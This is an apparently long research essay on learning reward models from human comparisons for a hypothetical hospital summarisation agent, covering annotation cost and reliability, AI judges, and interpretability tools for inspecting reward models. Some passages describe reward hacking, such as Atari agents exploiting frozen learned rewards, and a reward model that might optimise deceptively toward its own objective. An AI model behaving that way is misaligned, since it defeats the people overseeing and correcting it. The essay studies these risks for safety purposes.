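Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently. Predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores on the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better on Atari.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) finds a similar but smaller advantage for comparisons in judgements of aesthetic quality. Correlations between individual annotators' rankings and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items one at a time. Annotators also used the rating scale very differently: one's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because annotators don't have to interpret a scale.

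But a comparison can force an annotator to choose between two outputs she considers equal, which adds noise. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on generated video, raises this problem and points to yes-or-no checklists, on which annotators in earlier work agreed about 89% of the time. Checklists give a coarser reward, but they might still be the better way for the hospital to record facts, because the answer to "Does the summary list every allergy in the letter?" doesn't depend on what the other summary looks like. The doctors could then use comparisons only for matters such as readability.

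The remaining option is for a doctor to write the summary herself. Hubinger thought feedback could be easier to get and more reliable than such demonstrations. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also says that annotators are often better at choosing between responses than at writing them, and that collecting ideal responses at scale is too expensive.

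In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained language models on between 100 and 20,000 examples, split in different proportions between demonstrations and comparisons. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more data, comparisons became more useful than demonstrations. Models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as models trained on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. This held for summarisation, general helpfulness and school mathematics. Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, particularly in mathematics, but using demonstrations for less than a tenth of the data fixed this.

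So the advantage Hubinger claims seems real, but only once the agent has seen some demonstrations and the hospital can provide a few thousand examples. This is compatible with his proposal, since he suggests that other methods, such as inferring a reward from demonstrations, could produce an initial reward model for human feedback to refine.

However, Raghavendra and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the agent directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their results are therefore about the value of the data. DPO is also an alternative to reward modelling, since it uses the same feedback and has one fewer network to train. A hospital that chose DPO would have no reward model to inspect, and the reward model is half of what Hubinger wants people to examine.

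### Choosing informative pairs

A reviewer's time is limited, so it would help to show her the pairs that will teach the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. If the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the first option in a pair is preferred, any answer will count against at least one of them. In some tasks, though, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

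A more principled rule is to choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this rule to robots by maximising the mutual information between the person's answer and the unknown reward. Suppose the hospital is considering two rewards that seem equally likely. For one pair of summaries, the reviewer has a 95% chance of preferring summary A under the first reward and a 5% chance under the second. Her answer would provide about 0.71 bits of information about which reward is right, out of a possible 1. For another pair, she has a 50% chance of preferring A under both rewards. Her answer is just as hard to predict, but it provides no information because it can't favour either reward.

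The robot in that paper also assumes that a person attends only to certain features when answering each question, so it doesn't treat her answer as evidence about the features she ignored. This would matter to the hospital, since a reviewer concentrating on readability may choose a summary that omits an allergy without meaning that allergies are unimportant.

Studies disagree about whether carefully selecting which responses to label is worth the effort. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over existing methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels by choosing responses that were likely to differ a lot in quality, although an AI judge supplied those labels. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random sampling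 when training modern language models with DPO, though it tested one selection method on fairly small models.

*RENEW* (2026) suggests a partial explanation. It addresses a different problem, using preferences to train models that predict how an environment behaves. Selection helped when the model was already good and uncertain only in particular places. A model starting from scratch was uncertain about everything, so selection did little better than random selection. The hospital might therefore begin with random pairs and select them more carefully later. It should keep the held-out comparisons random throughout so that they still represent ordinary letters.

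### How many comparisons, and at what price

The number of comparisons needed varies a good deal even among narrow tasks. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons of a simulated robot opening a window. A standard method performed poorly with so few, while one that started from a rough hand-made reward and learned a correction to it did much better.

Summaries seem to need more comparisons. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, first using demonstrations taken from the same data and then DPO. Before this training, an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference 41% of the time. The rate fell to 20% after 230 comparisons, returned to its starting level after about 6,000, and reached 53% at 12,000. The researchers suggest that a small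 dataset damages an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve on it. The hospital can't know in advance how many comparisons it will need, but it can plot held-out agreement as they come in and see whether it is still rising.

The price of a human judgement depends mostly on how long it takes. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons take about five hours, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $416 for people to classify 5,000 TikTok comments, about 8 cents each. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a comparison of chatbot responses costs at least $1.30. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) quotes $2 to $5 and recommends three annotators per pair.

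A doctor would cost more than any of these. Suppose her time costs $100 an hour, and she needs five minutes to compare two summaries against a letter and fifteen to write one. A comparison then costs about $8 and a demonstration $25, so $25,000 buys the hospital 3,000 comparisons or 1,000 demonstrations. These figures are invented, but a ratio like this is plausible. When Raghavendra and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o produce both kinds of data for school mathematics, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a comparison. If checking each drug took as long as copying it out, comparisons would lose their cost advantage.

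For a narrow task, the cost of labels doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to training competitiveness. A developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals can afford tens of thousands of dollars and a few hundred hours of doctors' time. But these figures exclude the time people would spend examining the networks with transparency tools, which could be the larger expense.

### Judges who disagree, and errors that nobody sees

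The claim that feedback is reliable is less well supported than the claim that it is cheap. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers independently judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summarisation comparisons, where random choices would have agreed about 50% of the time.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of an assistant's responses after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of cases where their original preference was strong and 59% where it was slight.

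Experts aren't obviously more consistent. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. When the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still preferred opposite responses 9.2% of the time. The hospital therefore has to decide whose judgements to collect. Its own doctors are convenient to ask, but the family doctors will read the summaries.

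Jha also found about as much disagreement between the groups when one response came from a much better model as when the two models were closely matched. The Bradley-Terry model predicts more agreement as the gap in quality between the two responses widens. Jha measured the gap between the models' overall quality instead, so this isn't a direct test, but it gives some reason to doubt that judges' errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

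Disagreement between judges limits a reward model's held-out accuracy. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two judges each pick it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 60% of the time, q is about 0.72, so even a perfect reward model would match a judge's choices only about 72% of the time. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* similarly considers 68% to 75% a good score and warns that a higher one often means the model has learned the annotators' quirks.

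A majority vote of three such judges would be right about 81% of the time, but would cost three times as much. The hospital should probably pay for this on the held-out comparisons, where it needs accurate labels, and use single judgements for training, where random errors tend to average out.

Some disagreement reflects differing preferences rather than error. If 60% of doctors firmly want the drugs listed first and 40% firmly want the diagnoses first, the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.41 in favour of drugs. It would learn the same gap if every doctor leaned only slightly towards drugs, preferring them first 60% of the time, because a single score per summary can't show whether doctors are divided or nearly indifferent.

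Shared errors are worse because averaging doesn't remove them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most of the hospital's reviewers do that, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the held-out comparisons won't reveal the error because they contain it too. Training will then make the agent sound more confident.

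Average accuracy can also obscure rare errors. Suppose an allergy decides the right choice in 3% of pairs. A reward model that ignored allergies and guessed on those pairs would lose at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. With 400 held-out comparisons, chance moves the measured accuracy by four or five points either way, so nobody would notice the loss. To detect it, the developers would need a separate test with pairs that differ only in whether they mention an allergy.

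### Rewards that fit the same data

Even perfect judges' choices wouldn't determine a unique reward. Adding 5 to the score of every summary of one letter leaves all the predicted choices the same, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The hospital therefore can't take a score of 1.2 to mean "good enough". If all the summaries of a letter omit the allergy, the reviewer will still prefer one of them, and the reward model will still give it the highest score.

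*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains with an unlimited supply of different kinds of data. Some of this ambiguity never changes which behaviour is best. For example, when people compare only complete runs of a task, the data can't rule out a reward that adds a bonus when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, which is known as potential shaping. This could still confuse an inspector, who might find two reward models with quite different workings and no reason to prefer either.

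Other ambiguity does matter, because it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. If judges make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, how often they pick A over B shows how much better A is. Judges who never make mistakes reveal less, because their choices show only the order. Suppose such a judge ranks a summary that omits an allergy below a plain, complete one, and both below an excellent one. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 fit that order, and so do 0, 2 and 3. Suppose also that the agent can use a safe style that always produces the plain summary, or a risky style that is equally likely to produce the excellent summary or the one that omits the allergy. The risky style earns 1.5 on average under either set of rewards, while the safe style earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second, so the better style depends on which set the reward model learns.

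Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations barely constrain the reward wherever a new environment responds differently to the agent's actions. A reward function can explain the demonstrations perfectly and still take any values there. They find that noisy comparisons of arbitrary stretches of behaviour do better, because they leave open only the reward for events that couldn't happen in the training environment. This is a theoretical argument for feedback over demonstrations that Hubinger doesn't make. It also supports his rule that the agent should halt in unfamiliar states, because the data may not determine the reward there.

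All of these results assume unlimited data and judges whose errors match the formula. The hospital has only a few thousand comparisons, made by doctors who get tired, so its data will fit more reward functions than the theorems suggest. The network learns one of these depending on how it generalises, and it may well reward features that merely accompany good summaries.

### AI judges in place of people

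Many developers now have a language model make the comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues generated and labelled pairs of summaries this way for about 2 cents each, so $1,000 bought more than 50,000 pairs, compared with 769 pairs labelled by people. At every budget where they tested both, the AI-labelled data did at least as well as the human data. On helpfulness, human data overtook it for two of the three models they trained, but only at $13,000, a budget at which they didn't test AI-labelled data. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Mixing the two sources didn't combine their strengths.

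These experiments used another AI judge to evaluate the models, and it may favour models that learned from AI judgements. On the summaries, it agreed with the two human annotators 78% and 66% of the time, at least as often as they agreed with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, though the humans agreed so little that their level of agreement was easier to match.

AI judges have weaknesses of their own. Jha tested three, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. They also reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 45% of items when the two responses swapped places. To reduce this effect, Banerjee and colleagues ran their labelling judge 32 times per pair, shuffling the responses, and took the majority verdict. This makes the labels more stable, but a judge can still be consistently wrong. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models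 Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds the same limit in models that judge images of control tasks. Extra training for consistency helps when the judge is noisy, but not when it can't interpret the scene.

People and AI judges may work best together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several labelling methods against a trusted set of human labels. An AI judge given human guidance and relevant examples agreed with that set more often than unaided AI judges or ordinary human annotators did.

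In Hubinger's proposal, replacing the people with an AI judge would affect safety as well as price. The reward model would learn to predict another network's preferences, so even an inspector who understood the reward model perfectly would still need to know whether that network could be trusted. The judge would be a third network to examine, and probably a general-purpose one, which gives up much of what the hospital gained by choosing a narrow task. An AI judge that overlooked allergies would also do so in all 50,000 pairs, whereas different doctors at least sometimes overlook different things. And with no person watching the agent, nobody would see that the robot's hand is empty.

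The hospital could keep most of the savings by having an AI judge label most of the training pairs while doctors label the held-out comparisons, the allergy tests and a regular sample of the agent's latest summaries. A thousand comparisons at $8 each would cost about $8,000. The doctors' labels would let the hospital check the reward model independently of the judge that trained it, but this check would miss any error the doctors and the judge share.

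## Inspecting the reward model

Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't show what the reward model's scores depend on, which is one reason to examine its internal workings, as Hubinger proposes. The hospital can start this before it trains the agent, when a faulty reward hasn't yet done any harm.

### Why a reward might be easier to understand than an agent

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that an objective can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. They borrow an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Someone visiting a distant city can't predict the turns a local friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will get there. Michaud and colleagues expect agents' behaviour to become much more complicated as agents improve, while people's objectives stay about as complicated as they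 are now. Inspecting the reward should then become easier relative to inspecting the agent.

The weak point is that inspectors have to examine the network that judges whether behaviour meets the objective, and this network can be complicated even when the objective is simple to state. "Get to the airport" is a short description for someone who already knows what an airport is. The hospital's objective also fits in a sentence: the summary should accurately give the family doctor every important fact in the letter. But to score a summary, the reward model has to read the letter, match each drug and dose, and judge which facts are important, so it will probably be a language model about as large as the agent.

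The reward model may also have to grow with the agent, because it needs more knowledge to catch the agent's errors if they become subtler, even though the doctors still want the same thing. Skalse and colleagues showed that many different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour, so a network may have learned a simple objective in a needlessly complicated form.

### Wrong rules that gave the right scores

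Michaud and colleagues tested inspection on simple rewards they already knew. They trained networks to reproduce these rewards in small grid worlds and Atari games, then tried to work out what the networks had learned. Their main tool was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. For the grid worlds, they calculated how sensitive the reward was to a small change in each pixel. For Atari, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the reward changed.

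In one grid world, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The reward network received two images, one from before each move and one from after. It needed the first image to apply the true rule, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the saliency map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second image.

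The researchers guessed that the network had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible in the second image, and 1 if none is. This rule gives the right answer throughout ordinary play, since the goal vanishes only when the agent is standing on it. They tested the guess with counterfactual examples, which are inputs that somebody alters on purpose to see how the output changes:

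- With no goal block anywhere, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
- With two goal blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave a reward close to 0.
- With many goal blocks, it gave a large negative reward.

So the network had learned to penalise visible goal blocks. Michaud and colleagues then tried this reward in a world with a goal in both corners. It output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 the rest of the time, which was quite different from the true reward. Yet agents trained on it did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The same reward would be disastrous in a world where some object removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object and earn nothing by the true reward.

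The Atari results raise the same difficulty. In Breakout, where the player breaks blocks with a ball, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball's position. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display. The Seaquest display changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect a change in pixels, not recognize the digits. In Breakout, the score display changes one step too late for this to work.

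When the researchers hid the display, the Breakout reward's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest reward's outputs became very noisy. They then trained agents with and without the display, and measured how well each agent did by the game's real score:

| Game | Score display | Agent trained on the true reward | Agent trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
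| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the display reduced the return of agents trained on the learned rewards by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although the saliency maps would lead one to expect a larger drop in Seaquest. The exact percentages don't mean much, because they come without error margins and agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display. But one couldn't tell from the maps whether a reward would still train a reasonable agent.

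Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in the output as equally important. Doubling all the hospital's rewards changes every number, but the best summary is still the best. If the rewards of the best and second-best summaries are swapped, only two numbers change, perhaps by very little, but the agent learns to write the second-best one.

Some measures of the distance between two rewards allow for this, and Michaud and colleagues suggest one of them, EPIC, as a starting point for better methods. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that EPIC removes differences that can't affect the best behaviour, such as potential shaping, and then measures how closely the two rewards correlate. The resulting distance puts an upper limit on how differently agents trained on the two rewards can perform. STARC, a later family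 of measures, also gives a lower limit. Jenner and Gleave use potential shaping to convert a reward into an equivalent one that is easier to read on a plot.

The hospital would need the true reward to test accuracy with a distance measure, though, and it is only training a reward model because it doesn't have that. It could compare two reward models fitted to different doctors' judgements, or later compare its reward model with a reward recovered from the trained agent. A large distance would be a warning, but a small one could just mean that both contain the same error.

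The experiments also differ from the hospital's situation. Michaud and colleagues fitted their networks to the true scores, using examples of expert play, rather than to human feedback. They expected this to produce better rewards than noisy human data would, so it is worrying that the networks still learned such odd rules. But the results don't show whether inspectors can find errors that come from the judges, such as a preference for confident wording. The inspectors also had the game's own rule for comparison, which is how they knew the saliency map was surprising.

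### Changing the input and watching the score

Counterfactual examples were the most convincing part of that work, but the researchers had to make them by hand. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automated this. Their method takes a stretch of an agent's behaviour, picks one moment in it, and finds a different sequence of actions from there. The user sees both versions with the average reward for each. The method looks for pairs that are short, plausible and similar to each other, differ a lot in reward, start at an important moment, and are unlike pairs the user has already seen.

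They tested it on one learned reward, in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They trained a second network, rather than human users, on 800 of these explanations and measured how well it could predict the reward for new behaviour. The correlation was at most 0.60, so its predictions explained at most 36% of the variation in reward. Explanations with a large difference in reward helped the second network most, though a person might learn more from other kinds. If 800 well-chosen examples leave so much unexplained in a grid world, an inspector who has looked at a few dozen pairs of discharge summaries shouldn't feel confident about how the reward model scores the rest.

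The hospital can easily make counterfactuals by editing text. For example, it can delete the allergy from a summary, or reverse the order of drugs and diagnoses, and check whether the score changes.

A more exhaustive approach is to score every possible one-token response. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and symbols that make up a language model's vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten public reward models with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as a response, then examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

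Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One put "LOVE" at the top and slurs and words about violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" at the top, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to words for certain minority groups, and "homosexuals" was second from bottom in one. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear too often in the rejected responses that reward models train on. The hospital's reward model could go wrong in the same way. If the summaries that mentioned alcohol dependence happened to be badly written, it might learn to penalise any mention of alcohol dependence.

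In eight of the ten models, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This remained true of five models after the researchers allowed for common words being more positive. They think the preference may come from the general language models that the developers started with. If so, some of what an inspector finds in the hospital's reward model will not come from the doctors' judgements.

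Christian and colleagues also found that, for questions about the greatest or best thing, the reward models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. They suggest that asking people which response is better, and never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. The hospital cares a great deal about those differences, so it might also ask its reviewers which of two summaries is more dangerous.

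No search can cover every 200-word text, but the hospital could append each token in turn to a good summary and look for any that raise the score whatever the letter contains. Christian and colleagues used the model's gradients to search longer strings and found similar biases.

Counterfactuals and token searches are not transparency tools in Hubinger's sense, since they need only the reward model's inputs and outputs. This is partly an advantage, because an inspector who finds that deleting an allergy raises the score knows there is a problem without interpreting anything inside the network. But these methods find problems only in inputs that somebody thinks to try or that a search happens to reach.

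### How a language reward model arrives at its score

To look inside, it helps that the last step is simple. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and another part, called an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. Both add their output to a running list of numbers. A typical reward model takes the final list at the last token, h, and computes

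r = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot means that each number is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. If h were just (2, 1), with w = (0.5, 0.4) and b = −0.2, the score would be 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.

Because h is a sum, the score is a sum too. Suppose the initial representation of the text adds (0.4, 0) to h, component X adds (1.6, 0.5) and component Y adds (0, 0.5). Multiplying each by w gives contributions of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.2, and adding b gives the same score as before, 1.2. A plot of these contributions, known as an attribution plot, would show that X contributes by far the most to the score.

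*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents a software library for this kind of analysis. Nadaf applied it to two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, using about 695 preference pairs for each. Each model has 32 layers and therefore 64 components.

The library can also apply w to the running total after each layer, to see when the model starts to favour one response. In Skywork, the difference between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 separate objectives, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, depending on the kind of pair. In the attribution plots for both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three categories he reports.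 A reader would conclude from those plots that the late layers produce the judgement.

### When an attribution plot misleads

Activation patching tests that conclusion. The inspector runs the reward model on the preferred response, but replaces one component's output with the one it produced for the rejected response. If the score hardly changes, the preferred response's score didn't depend much on the difference between those two outputs.

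On one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. Patching the first two MLPs and the first attention part had the largest effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect.

Nadaf measured the disagreement with rank correlations, which are 1 when two methods put the components in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each average covers only three of the 695 pairs. Patching every component takes about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution. The six correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. They show that attribution can be badly misleading about causes, but six comparisons are too few to show how often it is.

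His explanation is that networks contain backups. Suppose that in the example above, Y makes up for most of the loss when X is removed, its contribution rising from 0.2 to 1.1. Removing X then lowers the score by only 0.1, even though the plot shows X contributing 1.0. Suppose also that an early component, E, adds nothing to the score directly but supplies the information that both X and Y use. The plot would show E at 0, but removing it would lower the score by 1.2. Someone at the hospital who trusted the plot might rule out E, edit X to remove a bias, and find that the bias was still there.

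This explanation is probably incomplete. Backups can't make up for a change to the last MLP, because no layers come after it. That MLP may contribute about the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping its output would change little. The large effects in the first layer aren't very informative, because nearly everything later in the network depends on it, so replacing its output is close to replacing the text.

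The practical advice still seems sound. Attribution is fast, so inspectors can use it to decide where to look, but they need patching or some other intervention before claiming that a component causes anything. But patching can put the network into an internal state that no real text would produce. Nadaf's library includes a check for this, which he describes as a partial fix.

Even a perfect result at this level would give the hospital only a list of components. A doctor could know that the eleventh attention part is important and still not know whether allergies affect the reward model's scores.

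### Breaking the score into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the activations at one point in a model using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from those few. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one idea that a person can recognise and label, whereas a single unit in the original network often responds to many unrelated things.

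Adding one to a finished reward model gives only an approximate account of the score, because the reconstruction is never perfect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this by building the autoencoder into the reward model, in a design they call SARM. They train the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a language model and throw away all the later layers. The score is then a weighted sum of the active features:

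r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_Mw_M

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. In the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model, this works out at 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one response. If a feature is active, changing its weight changes the score by an exactly predictable amount. If it isn't, nothing happens. So for this last step, there is no gap between attribution and cause.

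To test this control, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety questions and stayed about the same for everything else. The design didn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Their largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, higher than every model they compared it with, including one with 70 billion parameters. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with random starting values, the score dropped to 68.4.

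The labels are less convincing. There were too many features for people to examine, so GPT-4o described each one from examples of text that activated it. One feature is labelled "Ethical considerations", and its examples include a warning about sharing sensitive information and the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." That sentence is polite but has nothing to do with ethics, so the feature may partly track the tone of a helpful assistant. If so, an inspector who relied on the label would think the reward model was rewarding ethics when it was partly rewarding politeness.

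Some features were also active too rarely for anyone to label. For the hospital, a rare feature might be the one that responds to penicillin allergies. The final sum is easy to follow, but half of a large language model still determines which features are active, and that half is no easier to understand than before.

The approach is still worth considering, because the hospital's doctors could check the labels of the features that matter most in discharge summaries, and there may not be many. Leaving aside the use of features as rewards in their own right, SARM appeals as a tool for Hubinger's proposal mainly because it lets people give precise feedback on the inside of a reward model. For example, a doctor can say that a feature should count for less, and somebody can make that change.

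### Whether the reward model is optimising for something

Hubinger also suggests a more demanding check that the reward model performs no optimisation of its own. Optimisation here means searching through possibilities for the ones that do best by some internal objective. A reward model that did this might choose its scores for their effect on the agent rather than for how good the summaries were. Its scores could match the doctors' judgements on every pair they look at and still serve its own objective on other summaries.

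He takes this check from another of his eleven proposals, in which people train a network purely to make predictions and stop training if transparency tools find any optimisation. He raises two doubts there, and both apply to reward models. First, it may not be possible to draw a sensible line between optimising and modelling. A network that can answer "what is the best action for this person to take?" probably has to do some optimising. Second, a network might start to optimise, and become deceptive, before the tools could detect it.

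The first doubt applies even to the hospital. Its reviewers judge whether a busy family doctor would understand a summary. To predict their judgements well, a reward model may have to represent what the doctor would do after reading the summary, which means modelling someone choosing between actions. Banning all optimisation could therefore rule out a good reward model. Checking that drugs and doses match the letter shouldn't require any search, so a narrow task helps here.

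None of the tools described so far tests for optimisation. Saliency maps and attribution plots show where a score comes from, patching shows what it depends on, and SARM's labels describe subject matter. Nadaf's library has a detector with categories such as deception and self-preservation, but it measures whether a reward model gives higher scores to responses with those traits, not whether the model itself is optimising for anything. The detector also uses only one to three examples per category, and he warns that its correlations between categories are meaningless with so few.

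A direct test would look for signs of search, such as internal representations of summaries other than the one being scored, each with some kind of value attached. An inspector who found these could alter one of the values and see whether the score changed. Finding no such signs would be harder to interpret. To judge how much weight to give that result, the hospital could deliberately build some reward models that do search, mix them with ordinary ones, and see whether its inspectors could tell them apart. Neither Nadaf nor the groups led by Michaud and Zhang attempted this.

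The hospital can at least limit how much optimising its reward model can do by having it score each summary in a single pass, keep nothing in memory afterwards, and output only a number. A network with 32 layers can do only a short search in one pass. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score could do a much longer one.

### Checking the discharge-letter reward for length bias

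The tools are more useful when inspectors suspect something specific, for example that the hospital's reward model favours long summaries.

**Hypothesis.** Doctors prefer summaries that cover more of the important facts, and covering more takes more words, so the reward model may have learned to reward length itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between length and score in language reward models, before any correction. These correlations don't prove a bias, because longer responses may be better. The inspectors therefore need a more specific prediction, namely that adding words that carry no information will raise the score.

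**Counterfactual pair.** For each of 200 letters, they prepare a 120-word summary and a padded 180-word version with the same facts. A doctor confirms that the padding adds nothing. They use several kinds of padding, such as repetition, stock phrases and longer sentences, because a reward model that responds to only one kind may be rewarding a particular phrase rather than length. They also make a third version that replaces the patient's allergy with a harmless detail.

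On average, padding raises the score by 0.5 and losing the allergy lowers it by 0.3. If the two effects add up, a padded summary without the allergy scores 0.2 more than the short, complete one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would give a 55% probability that a doctor prefers the dangerous summary. The inspectors should also make and score this combined version, in case the effects don't add up. Comparing the bias with an omission also avoids the problem Michaud and colleagues had with saliency maps, because it shows that the bias is large enough to change which summary the agent should write.

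The inspectors already know from the pairs that padding raises the score, so they next test what inside the network causes this. Patching is awkward because the two summaries differ in length and their tokens don't line up, though it could still work at the last token. With a reward model like SARM, the inspectors can list the features that are more active in the padded versions, set the weight of each to zero in turn, and score everything again.

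If removing one feature cuts the gain from padding to 0.1 but leaves the allergy penalty at 0.3, that feature is responsible for most of the bias. The inspectors should also remove other features with similar weights, to check that the effect is specific to this one. They should then test summaries whose extra words contain real facts. If those summaries also lose their advantage, the feature tracks useful content as well as length, and removing it would damage the reward model.

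One shortcut is to find a direction in the activations that stands for "verbosity" and see whether moving along it raises the score. When Nadaf did this with Skywork, the score rose. But when he compared longer and shorter responses directly, Skywork gave the longer ones lower scores. He compared only three pairs, so either result could be wrong. The directions also look doubtful because moving towards either "confidence" or "hedging" raised the score, although the two are close to opposites.

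The inspectors should set their rule before they see any results. A reasonable rule is to reject the reward model if padding can outweigh a dangerous omission. Here the padding counts for 0.5 and the omission for 0.3, so the model fails, and the hospital shouldn't train the agent on it yet. Doctors can compare padded summaries with plain ones, the developers can refit the reward model with those judgements, and the inspectors can repeat the test with new letters and new kinds of padding.

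Leaving the feature's weight at zero would be quicker. However, Nadaf lists as an open question whether such a correction carries over to an agent that trains on the edited reward. A hospital that did this would also have to check the agent's own summaries for padding.

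## Training the agent against the learned reward

Once the reward model passes its tests, the hospital can train the agent against it. The agent should start as a model that has already learned to write reasonable summaries from doctors' examples. Training then repeats the loop that Leike's group proposed. The agent writes summaries for a batch of letters, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm raises the probability of summaries that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Every so often, reviewers compare some of the agent's latest summaries.

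The developers can freeze the reward model and use these new comparisons only as a check. The inspectors' findings about it then stay true, but the agent's summaries keep changing, so the reward model may end up scoring summaries unlike any it was trained on. Or the developers can keep updating the reward model with the comparisons, but the inspectors' findings then go out of date.

### Freezing the reward model or updating it

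*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment behind the DeepMind group's warning about frozen rewards. Agents played nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent first imitated an expert's play, then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. Only 500 of these comparisons came at the start. In most runs, a program that knew the real score judged the clips instead of a human.

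Their method updated the reward model throughout training. To test the effect of freezing it, they took the finished reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the beginning, it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward dramatically while the real score collapsed.

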